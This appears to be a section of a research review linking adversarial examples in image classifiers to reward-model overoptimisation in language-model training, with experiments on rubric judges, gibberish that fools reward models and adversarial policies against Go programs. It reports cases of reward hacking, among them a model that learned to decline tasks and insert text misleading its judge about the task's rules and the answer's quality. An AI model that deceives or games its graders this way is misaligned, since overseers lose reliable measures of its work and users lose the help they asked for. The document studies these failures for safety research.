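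Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, take the slow progress on small image perturbations as a warning. That problem is precisely defined, because the attacker can change each value by at most ε and succeeds if the network gives a wrong label. Anyone with the network's weights can use gradients to search for such a change. Even so, many published defences later failed.

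Much of the field has since moved on to large language models, where Rando and colleagues argue that it is harder both to defend a model and to test the defence. An attacker can write almost any text, so there is no obvious limit on the size of the change to defend against. A wrong label is easy to check, but whether a response is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Searching over words is also less reliable than following a gradient over pixels, so a failed automated attack is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. They caution that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress. Defences for language models may still work, but researchers will find it harder to know when one does.

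## Does the same gap open when the score is a learned reward or grade?

Developers of language models optimise against learned scores all the time, usually with no thought of attacking anything. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so they collect comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They then train a network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

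1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two rewards. If they are 3 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 88% of the time. The developers then train a language model to write answers with high rewards.

Training a language model on a learned reward has the same parts as an attack on an image classifier. The reward is the learned score, training is the search that raises it, and the outside criterion is what people would prefer on reflection.

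An attack on a picture searches only among small changes, so the original's label still serves as the correct answer. A language model in training writes whole answers, and there may be no similar answer that anyone has judged. Developers often limit how far the model drifts from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. A divergence of 5 means that answers are typically about 150 times more likely than before. Because the divergence is an average, limiting it does not limit how strange a single answer can be.

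The search also doesn't require an input gradient. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Best-of-n sampling is simpler: it generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Developers use both methods to improve the model, so the search doesn't require anyone who wants it to fail.

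### Reward keeps rising after quality has peaked

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of this search in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

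The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α sets how fast the answers improve at the start, and β sets how fast the improvement is lost. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

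Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. A penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Well-behaved random noise in the proxy would have slowed the rise in gold reward but not reversed it. The researchers therefore attribute the fall mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

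The gap can also open without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold reward.

However, optimising against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n sampling picks the same answer as it would with the true reward. Quality declines only if the errors favour the answers that the optimisation moves towards.

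How much can optimisation achieve before that happens? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

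σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The part that depends on M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which are relevant, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. If M is 300,000 and p is one in a thousand, setting N = 2pM gives a limit of about 3.6σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.2σ.

Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of this law with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They advise letting the KL divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The limit also helps with the comparison to adversarial examples. Running out of data can make gains level off even when there is no weakness for a search to exploit, but a fall needs some further cause.

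### The same curve with written criteria

Many developers now replace the reward model with a general language model that grades answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights this way on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark.

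Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, the stronger judge's scores would not have fallen.

Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by leaving a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut would raise the reward every time. When they left out about half, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% on science, compared with 50.4% when they left out none, and 30.1% on medicine, compared with 28.2%. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

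### Small edits and unrestricted searches

None of these experiments used small perturbations. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the image experiments. It started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers the higher reward, and made changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, typing errors and different layout. Leading reward models consistently lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

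In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the format of the final answer looks very much like a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label but has no bearing on whether the mathematics is right. The correct solutions always use one format and the incorrect ones another. Swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar rewards to an answer and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one they trained in the standard way.

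| Type of question | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

As with adversarial training on images, the model became more stable but less accurate on unaltered inputs. On safety questions, the changes reduced its accuracy less than the standard model's, but it still ended up less accurate because it had started lower. The changes were not chosen by searching for ones that fool a particular model, so these figures probably understate what a deliberate attack could do.

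A deliberate search causes much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) targeted the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the test. Their search used only the model's rewards, not its weights or gradients. One version of the search produced meaningless text with an average reward of 33.6, and another reached 43.8, while reference answers written by GPT-5 averaged 17.5. The gibberish scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same question 97.6% of the time in the first version and every time in the second. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never scored higher than the GPT-5 answer.

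Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and chosen perturbations, and the text resembles the unrecognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. But Zhang and colleagues put no limit on the KL divergence and designed their search to move away from ordinary language. Their result shows that the reward model gives such text high scores, but not that normal training would lead a language model to write it.

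*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies the remedy from image classification. The method trains a language model to find answers that one reward model scores highly but others do not, and adds them to the reward model's training data as poor answers. This made later reinforcement learning more stable, but took about three times the usual computation. The method can't find a bad answer that every reward model in the group rates highly, so it should miss weaknesses the models share and work best against the equivalent of what Crawford and colleagues call bugs.

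### When the better judge is wrong too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which shared weaknesses mattered. The gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers to train smaller judges, which then supplied the rewards for three language models. Some of the smaller judges gave a grade immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

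With judges that graded immediately, every language model ended up with high rewards and a falling gold score. A larger judge only delayed the fall. With judges that reasoned first, the gold score kept rising, but one model had learned to decline the task and add text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the response was. All of the roughly 100 answers the researchers inspected did this. Warning against it in the gold judge's instructions didn't help.

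The misleading answers also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, they beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark. The other two language models didn't do as well on that part.

The answers transferred from the small judge to the gold judge because the small judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without that written reasoning, and these led to the familiar pattern of high rewards and low gold scores. On ordinary answers, the two kinds of 4-billion-weight judge scored 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, so this test barely indicated how differently they would behave under optimisation.

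This result also weakens every experiment that uses a stronger model in place of people. A rising gold score could mean that the search has found answers that both models score too highly, though a falling one is still good evidence that something has gone wrong. Even a true measure of success can hide a problem if it is too broad. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots on rewards from a model that observes them, and checked the results against the simulator's own record. The robots completed their task more often as training went on, but one kind of failure also became more common.

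### A game in which the criterion is exact

The rules of the board game Go determine who has won, so the outside criterion is clear. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches per move.

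The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

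The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This learned score had been an excellent guide in games against itself, but it was wrong in the positions the adversary led it into.

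Without any further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but higher than expected for a player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time, so the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. It also doesn't depend on a small or invisible change, since every position arose from legal play and a person can learn to see the danger.

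KataGo's developer then started 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary lost nearly every game against the retrained KataGo, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, and trained new adversaries against each.

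| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known weak positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat, since the adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. A person would see only slight differences between these versions and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

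The weakness of Go programs is particularly hard to explain away, because the attacker can only make legal moves and, as Tseng and colleagues point out, a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to become robust. They suspect self-play training causes the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They think training against many more kinds of attack might fix it. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

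### How far do the image results bear on alignment?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment", because classifiers confidently accept so many pictures that people would reject. They expect alignment to be harder, since it also requires good behaviour over a vast space of possible inputs, and more than a decade of work has not solved the problem of adversarial examples.

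Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) connects the two problems through search. A function that judges whether an action looks good may be right on nearly everything that occurs naturally, but it isn't a safe target for a huge search for unnatural options. The main question is then whether training can make such a function robust. Davis quotes a 2018 exchange about this between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, and he thought no feasible amount of computing would remove them. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

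Davis cautiously favours Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at robust networks also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling results partly support each side, because robustness improved with size and data, as Christiano expected, but only slowly. Gaziv and colleagues' result also concerns pictures fairly close to real photographs, whereas a search for high rewards can move much further from real examples.

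Commenters on the essay raised a more basic objection. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted changes and a correct label for each changed input. With plans or long answers, researchers can't copy the label of a nearby original, so someone would have to judge each new case. That is slow, and the judges may have weaknesses too. One commenter thinks adversarial training treats particular symptoms and leaves the cause in place, which describes the Go defences fairly well.

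Another exchange concerns the argument that modern networks learn complicated concepts without leaving anything out, as when image generators remember that faces have nostrils. A commenter replied that a generator only has to produce typical samples, where nobody would expect adversarial examples, and that the trouble starts when someone asks for samples with an extremely high reward. If only one sample in 10¹⁰⁰ is that good, a million training examples will almost certainly include none, and the network will have learned nothing about what such a sample looks like. The results of the reward-model experiments are consistent with this reply. Choosing the best of a few answers stays close to ordinary sampling and usually helps, while stronger optimisation does the damage.

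### What would show a shared mechanism?

The two problems are clearly alike, but they could have different causes. An experiment modelled on the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could test this. Researchers could collect answers that a reward model scores highly but people reject, label them as the preferred answers, and train a new reward model on those labels alone. If the new model predicted people's choices between ordinary answers, the search for high-scoring answers must have exploited patterns that go along with quality, as non-robust features do. If the new model learned nothing useful, the search probably exploited faults specific to the original reward model.

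A second test would be whether misleading answers transfer between reward models. If shared data are the cause, an answer that misleads one reward model should also mislead others trained on the same comparisons starting from different random weights, and should work less well on models trained on different comparisons. The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't settle this, because the small judges that produced transferable answers had copied the gold judge's reasoning.

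The most direct test would be to train reward models that are equally accurate on ordinary answers and have seen the same amount of data, but differ in how easily small edits change their rewards. If the two problems share a cause, a language model optimised against the less sensitive reward models should improve for longer before its quality falls. In a promising first result from Wu and colleagues, a reward model trained on paraphrases led to answers that won up to 59% of comparisons with those from a standard one. But they didn't match the two models' accuracy, and one comparison can't show whether quality peaked later. People would also have to judge the answers, since those found by a search can mislead a stronger model too.
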